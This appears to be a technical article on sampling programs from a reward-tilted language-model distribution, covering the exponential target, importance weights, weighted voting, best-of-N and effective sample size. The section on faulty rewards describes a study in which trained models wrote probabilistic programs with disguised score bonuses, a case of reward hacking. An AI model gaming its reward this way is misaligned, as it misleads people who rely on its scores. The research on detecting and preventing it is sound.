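# Sampling programs from a reward-weighted language-model distribution: look-ahead values, importance weights and convergence

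## Language models as distributions over programs

Reward-weighted sampling gets better programs out of a language model after training. The model generates programs with different probabilities, and a test or a set of worked examples gives each finished program a score. A sampling algorithm combines the probabilities and scores so that high-scoring programs appear more often than they would from the model alone. This requires extra computation for every request but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The main alternative, fine-tuning, changes the parameters until ordinary sampling favours high-scoring programs. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats fine-tuning as doing the sampling computation in advance. Later requests then run fast, but a fine-tuned model satisfies a hard constraint only on average, whereas a sampler can enforce it on each output at request time.

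A program here can be ordinary source code, an agent workflow (code that arranges calls to language models and tools into a procedure), or a chain of reasoning steps ending in an answer. In each case, a model produces the text in steps, and a computer can run or check the result once it is complete.

### From step probabilities to program probabilities

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end token. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each one conditional on everything before it:

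$$p(s_{1:T}) = p(s_1)\,p(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots p(s_T \mid s_{1:T-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is step $t$ and $s_{1:T}$ is the finished program. If the model gives the steps of a three-step program probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the program has probability $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The first $t$ steps of an unfinished program, $s_{1:t}$, form a prefix.

If generation always stops eventually, these products add up to one over all finished programs. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over programs, even though there are too many to list. This distribution is called the prior, the Bayesian term for beliefs held before seeing the evidence, which here is the reward. The prior depends on the model, the prompt, and sampling settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities. A program's prior probability is the chance that the model generates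 it, which can differ from the chance that it works.

The size of a step is a design choice. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2023) mostly uses single tokens. For mathematical reasoning, *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj et al., 2025) ends each reasoning step when the model emits a delimiter. *BayesFlow* (Yuan, Zhou et al., 2026), a system that generates agent workflows, prompts the model to put a comment of the form "Step <n>:" before every major block of code, and each block is one step. A workflow is a graph of connected calls, but writing it as code gives the blocks a linear order. Programs with fewer blocks than the maximum get empty steps at the end so that T stays fixed in the formulas.

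Grouping tokens into blocks leaves the probability of the program unchanged, since the probability of a block is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An algorithm that works token by token can compare every possible next token, but there are far too many possible blocks to enumerate, so an algorithm that works block by block can only compare a sample of them. The advantage of blocks is that the algorithm has far fewer points at which to intervene, and a partial program made of complete blocks is easier to assess than one that breaks off in the middle of a variable name.

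### Why the reward comes last

The reward R is a number assigned to a finished program. For a coding task, it might be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Yuan and colleagues use validation accuracy, the share of a set of example problems that the workflow answers correctly. Neither reward can be computed for a prefix, because an incomplete function does not run. Murphy's formulation therefore sets the reward to zero at every token before the last.

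This matters because bad beginnings often look acceptable. Lew and colleagues asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters, and enforced the rule by blocking any token that would immediately break it. The model produced "mortg", "infl" and "meet". Each fragment obeys the rule so far but leaves the sentence with no natural way to continue. The right probability for an early token depends on how the text can end, which is why Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call the desired distribution "non-causal" in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

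One remedy is to sample rollouts, which are completions of a prefix that the model generates in the ordinary way. Each completion can be given a final reward, and the rewards from several rollouts indicate how promising the prefix is. Puri and colleagues instead use a process reward model, a separate model trained to score unfinished reasoning. This takes less compute than a batch of rollouts, but the scores are still only estimates.

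Most algorithms in this area work on many candidate programs at once. Each candidate, finished or not, is called a particle. A sampler can copy promising particles and drop weak ones as it runs.

### A two-step example

Suppose that every program has two steps. The model first picks A or B, for example two ways of reading an input file, with probability 1/2 each. The second step fills in the rest. After A, the model completes the program successfully with probability 0.9; after B, with probability 0.1. A successful program has R = 1 and any other has R = 0. The test is deterministic, so the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 come only from which second step the model samples.

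| First step | Result | Reward | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| A | failure | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| B | success | 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| B | failure | 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

Plain sampling succeeds half the time. The prior does not favor A at the first step, but 90% of the probability of success (0.45 out of 0.50) comes from programs that start with A. Programs that start with B succeed less often and account for the other 10%.

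### Searching for one program or sampling many

Extra computation at inference time (when the model is in use) can go toward searching for the single best program or toward sampling programs from a distribution in which good ones are common. Both procedures generate and score many candidates, so they may look alike despite their different goals.

The simplest search is best-of-N, which draws N programs independently, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. In the example, five draws contain at least one success with probability 1 − 1/32, about 97%, which is enough for someone who needs only one passing program. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) points out that the outcome of best-of-N depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution, not its mean. A model that always scores 0.6 has a higher mean than one that scores 0.9 on a tenth of its attempts and 0.3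 on the rest, but the second model has the higher expected best score from N = 7 onward.

In the same example, a sampler that discards failures and otherwise keeps the prior's relative probabilities returns programs beginning with A nine times in ten and programs beginning with B one time in ten. Best-of-N ranks successful programs equally, whether they begin with A or B. Instead of discarding failures, most methods in this area multiply each program's probability by an exponential of its reward, which makes weaker programs rarer without eliminating them.

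Pure optimisation fails most clearly when the quantity to maximise is probability itself. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked prefixes at each step and deletes the others. Lew and colleagues report that a wide beam completes "The Fed says" with the single word "no". That completion has a log probability of −11.74, which is a probability of roughly 8 in a million, so sampling from the model would almost never produce it. It ranks highest because the probability of longer sentences, though large in total, is split among an enormous number of them, many nearly identical. More computation makes this problem worse for beam search but brings a sampler closer to its target distribution.

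Many different reasoning chains can likewise lead to one answer, and the probability of the answer is the sum of those chains' probabilities. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the common shortcut of finding one highly probable chain and using it to approximate the sum. The paper contrasts this with self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the most common answer.

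The two goals also call for different algorithms. Tolpin and Wood (2015), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimation by Search in Probabilistic Programs*, compare the goals to two versions of a gambling problem. In the first, every pull of a slot machine counts towards the winnings, while in the second only the final choice of machine counts, so the gambler can experiment with earlier pulls without penalty. A strategy that is optimal for one version can be suboptimal for the other. Tolpin and Wood designed their algorithm for the second version, in which a sample is useful only if it beats the best so far.

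A process reward model is only an approximation, and a search that maximizes its score will tend to find the places where the approximation fails (reward hacking). Puri and colleagues also argue that such errors move the peak of a distribution more than its typical set, the region where most of the probability lies. This seems right for a learned reward with isolated mistakes, but the argument is much weaker when the reward is a thorough test suite. Errors also affect a sampler, because it gives extra weight to whatever the reward overrates. Practical systems can combine sampling with maximization. BayesFlow, for example, samples a pool of workflows and then returns the highest scorer along with the pool.

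### Uses for a varied set

Someone who trusts the reward and needs one program can stop at the first success. A varied set is valuable when the reward is a rough guide. For example, two workflows might answer 85 and 84 of 100 validation examples correctly. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the data barely distinguish them. If the workflows work in different ways, there is good reason to keep both until they can be compared on new examples. The user may also care about things the reward leaves out, such as running cost.

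Variety also helps further search. Evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve can select only from the candidates in their pool. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore argues for training models to produce varied, competent solutions and letting the search choose among them. It judges solutions to be different when they do well on different parts of the reward, since such solutions probably approach the problem in different ways.

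Raising the temperature is an easy but poor way to get varied outputs. In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026), a temperature of 1.5 made outputs more diverse but typically reduced correctness, by 9% on average. A search that scored candidate paths as it ran also increased diversity, but reduced correctness by only 0.6%.

Varied programs support averages and estimates only if they are drawn from a known distribution, so a hand-picked assortment is not enough. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) notes that beam search and its diverse variants do not draw from any well-defined distribution, so their outputs would introduce substantial bias into reinforcement learning. Sampling yields diverse workflows only to the extent that the distribution is spread out, though Yuan and colleagues say it does so "naturally". If a model puts nearly all its probability on one approach,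 sampling will return that approach almost every time.

### Origins in probabilistic programming

The central ideas predate large language models and come from probabilistic programming, in which a researcher models an uncertain situation as an ordinary program that makes random choices and can reject its own run. In an example from *Monolingual Probabilistic Programming Using Generalized Coroutines* (Kiselyov and Shan, 2009), the program chooses at random whether the day is cloudy, whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and it fails unless the grass ends up wet. The probability of rain given wet grass can then be computed from the runs that don't fail. In that field, the program is the whole source of randomness, so a program sampled from a language model corresponds to a single run, or trace. Tolpin and Wood give the probability of a trace as the product of the probabilities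 of its random choices, times a factor for how well it fits the evidence.

Kiselyov and Shan treated a program's possible runs as a tree of choices and introduced importance sampling with look-ahead to explore it. At each choice, their sampler expands every child by one level, records any run that has already finished, drops the branches that have failed, and picks among the rest in proportion to their remaining probability. It then multiplies the run's weight by the total remaining probability, so that dropping failed branches does not distort the final estimate. They tested the sampler on a model of how musical motifs develop in early Beethoven sonatas, where the relevant probabilities were around one in ten million, too low for plain trial and error. With 90 seconds per trial, it roughly matched a specialised system that had 30 seconds; with equal time, it did worse on several motifs.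 Kiselyov and Shan say that their short look-ahead helps only when the evidence about a choice arrives soon after the choice, so it does not help with a reward that appears at the very end of a program. Rollouts that run to the end are one way to handle such rewards.

Dohan and colleagues brought the framework to language models in 2022. They described chains of model calls as probabilistic programs whose random choices are strings, and treated a verifier, a model that judges whether reasoning is valid, as evidence to condition on. They identified efficient inference as the core technical challenge but used nothing more advanced than rejection sampling. A year later, Lew and colleagues introduced a particle method that needs about as much computation as beam search. Zhao and colleagues then addressed targets where only the complete text has a score, and trained functions to predict how promising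 a prefix is.

Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026), in *PPDL*, have since built a programming language around the idea. The developer writes a workflow once, marks the points where a score should count, and gets back a distribution of outputs instead of a single one. In their demonstration, a model first plans and then writes a function for the nth centred hexagonal number. Another model call scores the plan, and an automatic code checker scores the code. Of five particles, three returned the formula 1 + 3n(n + 1), which gives 331 for n = 10 instead of the correct 271, and a fourth returned a variant with the same error. The fifth returned the correct formula, 1 + 3n(n − 1). A majority vote would have chosen a wrong formula, but the weighted distribution put 99.99% of its probability on the correct function. A code checker cannot usually detect a wrong sign in a formula, so the score on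 the plan presumably accounts for most of this result.

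## The distribution that combines model probability with reward

Written out in full, the usual target for reward-weighted sampling is

$$q(s) = \frac{p(s)\,e^{\lambda R(s)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s} p(s)\,e^{\lambda R(s)}$$

Here $s$ is short for a finished program $s_{1:T}$. The tilt strength λ sets how much the reward counts. At λ = 0 the target q equals the prior, and larger values move probability towards high-scoring programs. A program with zero probability under the prior also has zero probability under q, whatever its reward.

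The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels in the ratio of two programs' probabilities, because $q(a)/q(b)$ equals $p(a)/p(b)$ times $e^{\lambda(R(a)-R(b))}$. The probability of a single program depends on Z, which is a sum with too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, and each term requires running a program to find its reward. But Z is the average of $e^{\lambda R}$ over programs drawn from the prior, so a sampler can estimate it.

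In the two-step example from the previous section, the sum has four terms. At λ = 1, Z = 0.5e + 0.5 ≈ 1.859. The probability of success rises from 0.50 to e/(1+e) ≈ 0.73, and the probability of starting with A rises from 0.50 to 0.68. The target therefore changes the first step too, although the reward arrives only after the second.

### Why the reward goes in an exponent

The exponential form follows from a trade-off between gaining reward and staying close to the model. The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For any distribution π over programs,

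$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_s \pi(s)\log\frac{\pi(s)}{p(s)}$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$ is zero when π and p are the same, positive otherwise, and large when π often produces programs that p almost never does. The target q is the only distribution that maximises $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, which is λ times the mean reward, minus the divergence from the prior p.

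The proof takes two lines. By definition, $\log q(s) = \log p(s) + \lambda R(s) - \log Z$. Putting this into the formula for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ and rearranging gives

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π = q. Since log Z does not depend on π, q is the unique maximiser and the maximum is log Z. Yuan and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier to derive the same result for workflows. Dymetman (2026) gives the shorter argument above in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, and also traces how statistical physicists, control theorists and language-model researchers arrived at the formula separately.

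In the two-step example at λ = 1, the prior scores 0.5 on this objective, because its mean reward is 0.5 and its divergence from itself is zero. A distribution that always succeeds, and otherwise keeps the prior's proportions, scores 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31. This is lower than the prior's score because its mean reward is 0.5 higher but its divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The target scores 0.62.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same objective, usually written as mean reward minus β times the divergence, with β = 1/λ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that such training fits the model's parameters to q, the same distribution that a sampler targets.

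The formula also looks like Bayes' rule, with the exponential in place of the likelihood. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the exponential a "pseudo-likelihood", since it need not be the probability of any data. Bayes' rule therefore does not determine the value of λ. For example, if R is validation accuracy and λ = 1, a perfect score counts e times as much as a score of zero, whether there are 10 examples or 1,000. λ would have to grow with the number of examples for each correct answer to count as separate evidence.

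### How fast the mean reward rises

Write m for the mean reward under q. As λ increases, the probability of each program changes at the rate $q(s)(R(s) - m)$, so programs above the mean gain probability and programs below it lose. Multiplying this rate by R(s) and adding up over all programs gives

$$\frac{dm}{d\lambda} = \mathbb{E}_q[R^2] - m^2 = \mathrm{Var}_q(R)$$

The mean reward never falls as λ grows, because it changes at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which is never negative. Yuan and colleagues use this fact to prove that their target has at least as high a mean reward as the prior. *BRAT* (2026) gives the increase as the variance of the reward integrated from zero to the chosen λ. If every program the model writes scores about the same, no practical λ will raise the mean reward much.

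### How weak the tilt is at λ = 1

Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 and use validation accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1, as the reward. With these choices, the reward shifts the model's probabilities only mildly. The largest possible boost is a factor of e, about 2.7, for a perfect workflow relative to one that gets everything wrong. A workflow with 80% accuracy gets a boost of only 1.22 relative to one with 60%.

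The mean gain has a ceiling as well. The best case is a pass/fail reward and a model that passes with probability 1/(1+√e), about 0.378. The tilt raises this to 0.622, a gain of

$$\frac{\sqrt{e}-1}{\sqrt{e}+1} \approx 0.245$$

Graded rewards cannot give a higher tilted mean than pass/fail rewards with the same prior mean. Suppose the tilted mean of some graded reward is c, so that the prior average of $(R-c)e^R$ is zero. The function $(R-c)e^R$ is convex in $R$ between 0 and 1, so moving the scores out to 0 or 1 without changing their prior mean cannot lower its average, and therefore cannot lower the tilted mean.

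Real gains will usually be much smaller. If the accuracies of the workflows that a model writes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is 0.01, and the tilt adds about one percentage point to the mean. The target stays close to the prior, with a divergence of about 0.005 according to an approximation in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), half of λ² times the variance. An improvement of several points over the model's average would then have to come from another part of the system, such as returning the best workflow found.

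### Stronger targets

The obvious remedy is a larger λ. With a pass/fail reward, each unit of λ multiplies the odds of success by e:

| Tilt strength | Boost for success | Success rate, prior 50% | Success rate, prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

For graded rewards, the useful range of λ depends on how spread out the rewards are. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the rewards for a prompt as a mixture of two bell curves and finds that the tilt raises the mean of each curve by λ times its variance. If a curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, λ = 10 raises its mean by 0.1, or one standard deviation. A very strong tilt puts almost all the probability on the curve with the larger variance, even if its original mean was lower. This model must fail at large λ when the rewards are accuracies, which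 cannot exceed 1. As the mean approaches the maximum, the variance shrinks and further increases in λ raise the mean by less. In the smooth, one-dimensional setting of *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), the variance falls roughly as 1/λ².

A strong tilt is also harder to sample from, because a few programs end up with most of the weight.

For code with tests, a developer may prefer to drop the exponential and discard every program that fails a test. This gives the prior conditioned on passing every test, which is also the limit of q as λ grows, provided that the model can write a passing program. If it cannot, the conditional distribution is undefined, but q is still defined and favours programs that pass more tests, as long as the reward gives partial credit.

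Another target, the power distribution, uses no external reward. It raises the probability of each finished program to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to one. This is the same as a tilt with log p(s) as the reward and α − 1 as the strength. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine the power with a reward tilt in one target proportional to $p(s)^\alpha e^{\beta R(s)}$, where β is their symbol for the tilt strength.

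*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the power distribution resembles low-temperature sampling but differs from it. Lowering the temperature sharpens and rescales the probabilities at each step, while the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole programs. Suppose a model picks first step C with probability 0.6 and then one of ten equally likely endings, or picks D with probability 0.4 and then always the same ending. Squaring and rescaling at each step raises the probability of C to 0.69. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole programs lowers it to 0.18, because each program that starts with C has probability 0.06 and the one that starts with D has probability 0.4.

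Whether power sampling improves the programs depends on how well the model's confidence tracks correctness. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues cite work by Karan and Du in which power sampling performed comparably to reinforcement learning. But in the two-step example from the previous section, the success rate stays at 50% for every α, because the most likely failure, after B, is exactly as probable as the most likely success, after A. The power distribution also converges on the most probable text as α grows without limit, and beam search ended up with the one-word completion "no" because it looks for that same text.

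### Quality, variety and programs that do the same thing

When λ is very large, q puts almost all its probability on the programs with the highest reward, or on a single program if one is best. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward, and that plain reward maximisation leads to the same result. They cite earlier studies in which such training made outputs less fluent and more repetitive, in tasks from translation to code generation.

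At moderate λ, q has the smallest divergence from the prior of any distribution with the same mean reward, as Dymetman proves. But moving away from the prior doesn't always reduce variety. Suppose the model writes one failing program 90% of the time and each of ten working programs 1% of the time. Conditioning on success moves the distribution far from the prior, but it leaves ten equally likely programs where one used to dominate. Tilting the prior towards reward can therefore add variety at first if the prior concentrates on a failing program.

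It also matters what counts as different. Many texts compute the same function: they differ in variable names, comments or the order of independent lines. If the reward depends only on behaviour, all these texts get the same boost. Let P(f) be the total prior probability of the texts that compute function f. Then

$$q(f) \propto P(f)\,e^{\lambda R(f)}$$

Programs that compute the same function keep their original relative probabilities at every λ. A sampler can therefore return a thousand distinct programs that all do the same thing, and raising λ until only one function remains would still leave every program that computes it. Counting distinct texts thus overstates variety. Running the programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs gives a better count, although a finite set of inputs can miss a difference.

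The power distribution depends on spelling even more. If the ten endings after C are ten spellings of one function, that function has a prior probability of 0.6, but squaring cuts it to 0.18 only because the probability is split among the ten spellings. Tilting by reward does not penalize a function for having many spellings.

### When the reward is wrong

The most serious objection to the target is that it inherits every fault in the reward. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a target that does not express what people want and sampling badly from the target. More computation helps only with the sampling. To guard against one way of exploiting the reward, Yuan and colleagues use a prompt for repairing crashed workflows that forbids the model from hiding errors inside exception handlers.

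In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) studied a reward that looks unusually principled. A language model wrote probabilistic programs to explain data, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that each program assigned to the data. The probabilities a program assigns to all possible datasets should add up to one, so that raising some means lowering others. General-purpose probabilistic languages do not enforce this, so a program can add an arbitrary bonus to its own score or count one observation twice. Karwowski and colleagues call it likelihood hacking when the total differs from one.

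The data were three coin flips, which have eight possible outcomes. An honest program that treats every bias of the coin as equally likely gives probability 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails, and 1/12 to each of the other six outcomes. One exploit added a constant of about 9.21 to the log score, which multiplies the probability of every outcome by 10,000, so the probabilities sum to 10,000 instead of 1. Other programs had bonus terms with names such as "regularisation" and "bias_prior", which made them look like normal modelling practice.

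Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, to write such programs in PyMC, a Python library. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty and requested 800 programs per step in two runs of 29 and 28 steps. Every five steps, they took five to ten programs and added up the probabilities each assigned to the eight outcomes. By step 5, they had found one hacked program among the eight tested in each run.

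No program can legitimately score above zero in this task, since no probability exceeds one. But 64 of 17,522 valid programs in the first run and 42 of 17,042 in the second scored above zero, and some reached the researchers' cap of +20. A numerical audit of 108 positive-scoring programs found evidence of hacking in 86 and was inconclusive for the other 22. Exploits appeared early but had not become common when the runs ended. The instructions listed the bonus function among the allowed constructs, which probably made it easier to find.

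The study used reinforcement learning and did not sample from q. Its results still bear on sampling because some exploits appeared before any training. A heuristic check flagged 0.79% of 1,400 programs from seven untrained models, and one exploit in the catalogue, with a score of +7.62, dates from step 0 of training. If one program in a thousand carried the 10,000-fold bonus and was otherwise like the rest, those programs would take up 91% of the target at λ = 1. With a reward between 0 and 1, their share could grow to at most 0.27%. When validation accuracy is the reward, this weak tilt limits both its benefit and the damage from its errors.

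Karwowski and colleagues fix this by restricting the language. In their safe version, a program must observe each data point exactly once, cannot use it before then, cannot add free-standing terms to its score, and can score data only against normalised distributions. They prove that every program obeying these rules assigns a total probability of one, because its score factors into one normalised distribution per data point, each conditional on the points already observed. For these programs, a higher expected score on new data does mean a closer match to the process that produced the data.

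Their checker for PyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a hand-picked set and accepted one honest program, which is too small a sample to show how often it raises false alarms. Among 37,339 valid programs from training, it rejected all 116 that had positive rewards. The checker cannot be complete, because Python code can alter a model while it runs. A checker for Stan, a more restricted language, allows firmer guarantees but excludes some legitimate work. Of 1,163 Stan models collected from the web, 62% fitted the rules with at most minor changes. Karwowski and colleagues estimate that wider use of proper priors and a built-in way to mix distributions would raise this to 79.5%.

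A normalised program can still overfit. If it assigns probability 1 to the observed coin flips, it gets the highest score a normalised program can get. Detecting this requires data that was withheld from the model when it wrote the program.

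## Weighting finished programs by their reward

The most direct way to approximate the target distribution is self-normalised importance sampling. It uses only finished programs and has three steps:

1. Draw N programs independently from the prior.
2. Run each program to find its reward $R_i$, and give it the importance weight $w_i = e^{\lambda R_i}$.
3. Divide each weight by the total, so that the normalised weights $W_i = w_i / \sum_j w_j$ add up to one.

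The model samples each program with its prior probability, and the weight multiplies the program's influence by $e^{\lambda R}$. With enough samples, the program's share of the total weight therefore approaches its target probability. The programs and their normalised weights $W_i$ form the weighted empirical distribution. The weighted average over the sample estimates an average under the target, such as the mean running time. A user who wants one program draws it from the sample with probabilities $W_i$. Resampling draws N programs this way, with replacement, and gives an unweighted set in which high-reward programs tend to appear several times and low-reward ones tend to disappear.

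Suppose five draws in the two-step example contain three successes and two failures. At λ = 1, each success has weight e and each failure has weight 1, so the successes hold 80% of the total weight, compared with 73% under the target. The average weight, 2.03, estimates the constant Z, which is 1.86. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) shows that this estimate is correct on average for any number of draws N. Weighted averages converge to the right values as N grows, but they are biased when N is small. With one draw, weighting has no effect, because the single program gets all the weight whatever its reward. In this example, a program chosen by weight from N draws succeeds 50% of the time with N = 1, 61.6% with N = 2 and 71.2% with N = 10.

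### Programs drawn from a different prompt

Another prompt may produce better candidates, for instance one that lists the test cases that earlier programs failed. Let g be the distribution that the samples actually come from, known as the proposal. The weight then becomes

$$w(s) = \frac{p(s)\,e^{\lambda R(s)}}{g(s)}$$

The factor p/g cancels the effect of the new prompt. Suppose, in the two-step example, the new prompt makes the model choose A with probability 0.9 without affecting the second step. Programs that start with A get a factor of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and those that start with B get 0.5/0.1 = 5. Successes after B are rare in the sample, but each one counts nine times as much as a success after A.

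The proposal must give some probability to every program that matters under the target, because weighting cannot correct for a program that is never sampled. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* that the basic importance-sampling estimate is correct on average under this condition, but its variance can be higher or lower than that of plain sampling. If the proposal almost never produces an important program, that program gets a very large weight when it does appear.

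The formula also requires the probability of each program under both prompts, which some commercial providers do not disclose. If the model reasons in words before it writes the code, a program's probability is the sum over every line of reasoning that can lead to it, and there are too many to add up. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) avoids the problem by sampling from the prior itself, so p/g equals one and only the reward is needed. A user willing to adopt the revised prompt as the new prior can do the same.

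### Weighted voting

The target probability of an answer a is the total target probability of all the reasoning chains that reach it, and the sample estimates this total by

$$q(a) \approx \sum_{i:\ \text{answer}(i)\,=\,a} W_i$$

Each chain's vote therefore has weight $W_i$, and weighted majority voting returns the answer with the largest total weight. At λ = 0 all votes are equal, and the method is ordinary self-consistency. As λ grows, the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring chains, and the method approaches best-of-N.

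Suppose six of ten chains give one answer with a reward of 0.5 each, and the other four give a second answer with a reward of 0.9 each. At λ = 1, the total weights of the two answers are 9.89 and 9.84. At λ = 5, the second answer holds 83% of the weight. In general, a group of k chains outweighs a group of m once λ times its advantage in reward per chain exceeds log(m/k).

Because source code has no final answer to compare, *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) groups programs that give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Programs that differ only in variable names therefore count as votes for the same behaviour. This helps most when several programs pass every test but behave differently on other inputs, because the vote favours the behaviour that the model produces most often.

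### Best-of-N and errors in the reward

Best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring program, so a larger N gives it more chances to find an error in the reward. Suppose one program in a thousand exploits a gap in the tests and scores 1, while no other program scores above 0.9. Best-of-10 returns an exploit 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time, and best-of-5,000 99% of the time. Under the target at λ = 1, exploits stay below the 0.27% ceiling from the previous section, however many programs the sampler draws. A large λ allows a much higher share. If the other programs all score 0.6, exploits make up 75% of the target at λ = 20.

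Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured how far the true reward of best-of-N falls short of that of a good comparison distribution π. For rewards between 0 and 1, and N large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward on programs from the prior. The coverage C is the average of π(s)/p(s) over programs drawn from π. If π is the prior conditioned on success, and the model succeeds with probability m, then C = 1/m. The first term shrinks as more good programs enter the pool, and the second grows as the search reaches more errors in the reward. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the shortfall grows like ε√N, up to logarithmic factors.

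They tested the prediction on GSM8K, a set of elementary school maths problems, with the small model Phi-3-Mini and N = 8,192. Selecting answers with the smallest of four reward models made accuracy 5.6% lower than with no selection, while selecting with the largest made it 13.1% higher. A very large N is therefore harmful mainly when the reward model is weak.

In best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and how strongly the method selects for reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of N rewards has density $Nx^{N-1}$, which is close to $Ne^{-N(1-x)}$ near $x = 1$. Best-of-N then behaves much like a tilt with $λ = N$. Importance sampling controls computation and selection strength separately, so more samples improve the approximation without strengthening the tilt. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same connection in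 Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of candidates random. For evenly spread rewards, its output is almost indistinguishable from the exponential target.

Huang and colleagues separate the two settings differently. Their algorithm drops programs whose reward is below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far their reward exceeds it. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, it raised accuracy by 0.9%, while best-of-N lowered it. They also criticise exponential weights because in some problems no value of λ gives the best achievable guarantee, and because rejection sampling, which accepts each draw with probability proportional to its weight, can need on the order of $e^{\lambda}$ draws, which is fewer than three at λ = 1 but about 485 million at λ = 20.

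Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N using a different criterion, how often the returned output beats an ordinary draw from the model. They measure the reward's errors by how often it ranks a pair of outputs wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the linear weights can do arbitrarily worse. Best-of-N still exploits the reward's errors when N is too large, so they propose a variant whose guarantee does not weaken as N grows. The disagreement matters less for programs that either pass or fail, because both analyses find that a well-tuned best-of-N does about as well as possible. Choosing N without access to the true reward remains difficult.

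### When a few programs hold all the weight

Weighted samples become useless when one program holds nearly all the weight, a failure known as weight degeneracy. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. Suppose 99 programs have 60% accuracy and one has 90%. At λ = 1, the best program weighs 1.35 times as much as each of the others, and the ESS is 99.9. At λ = 20, it weighs 403 times as much and holds 80% of the total weight, and the ESS falls to 1.55. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a more lenient measure, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised weights, which gives 4.1 for the same sample.

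Degeneracy cannot occur at λ = 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the programs come from the prior. Every weight w is then between 1 and e, so $(w-1)(w-e) \le 0$ and therefore $w^2 \le (1+e)w - e$. If a is the average weight, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N} \ge \frac{a^2}{(1+e)a - e} \ge \frac{4e}{(1+e)^2} \approx 0.79$$

At λ = 1, the ESS is lowest for a pass/fail reward with about 27% of programs passing. For a general λ, the lower bound on the ESS as a fraction of the sample size is $4e^{\lambda}/(1+e^{\lambda})^2$, which falls to 2.7% at λ = 5 and to less than one part in a hundred million at λ = 20. At that λ, a difference of 0.1 in accuracy changes the weight by a factor of 7.4. The ESS is high at λ = 1 because the tilt is weak. A high ESS also does not show that the sample is varied, since 100 copies of one program have an ESS of 100.

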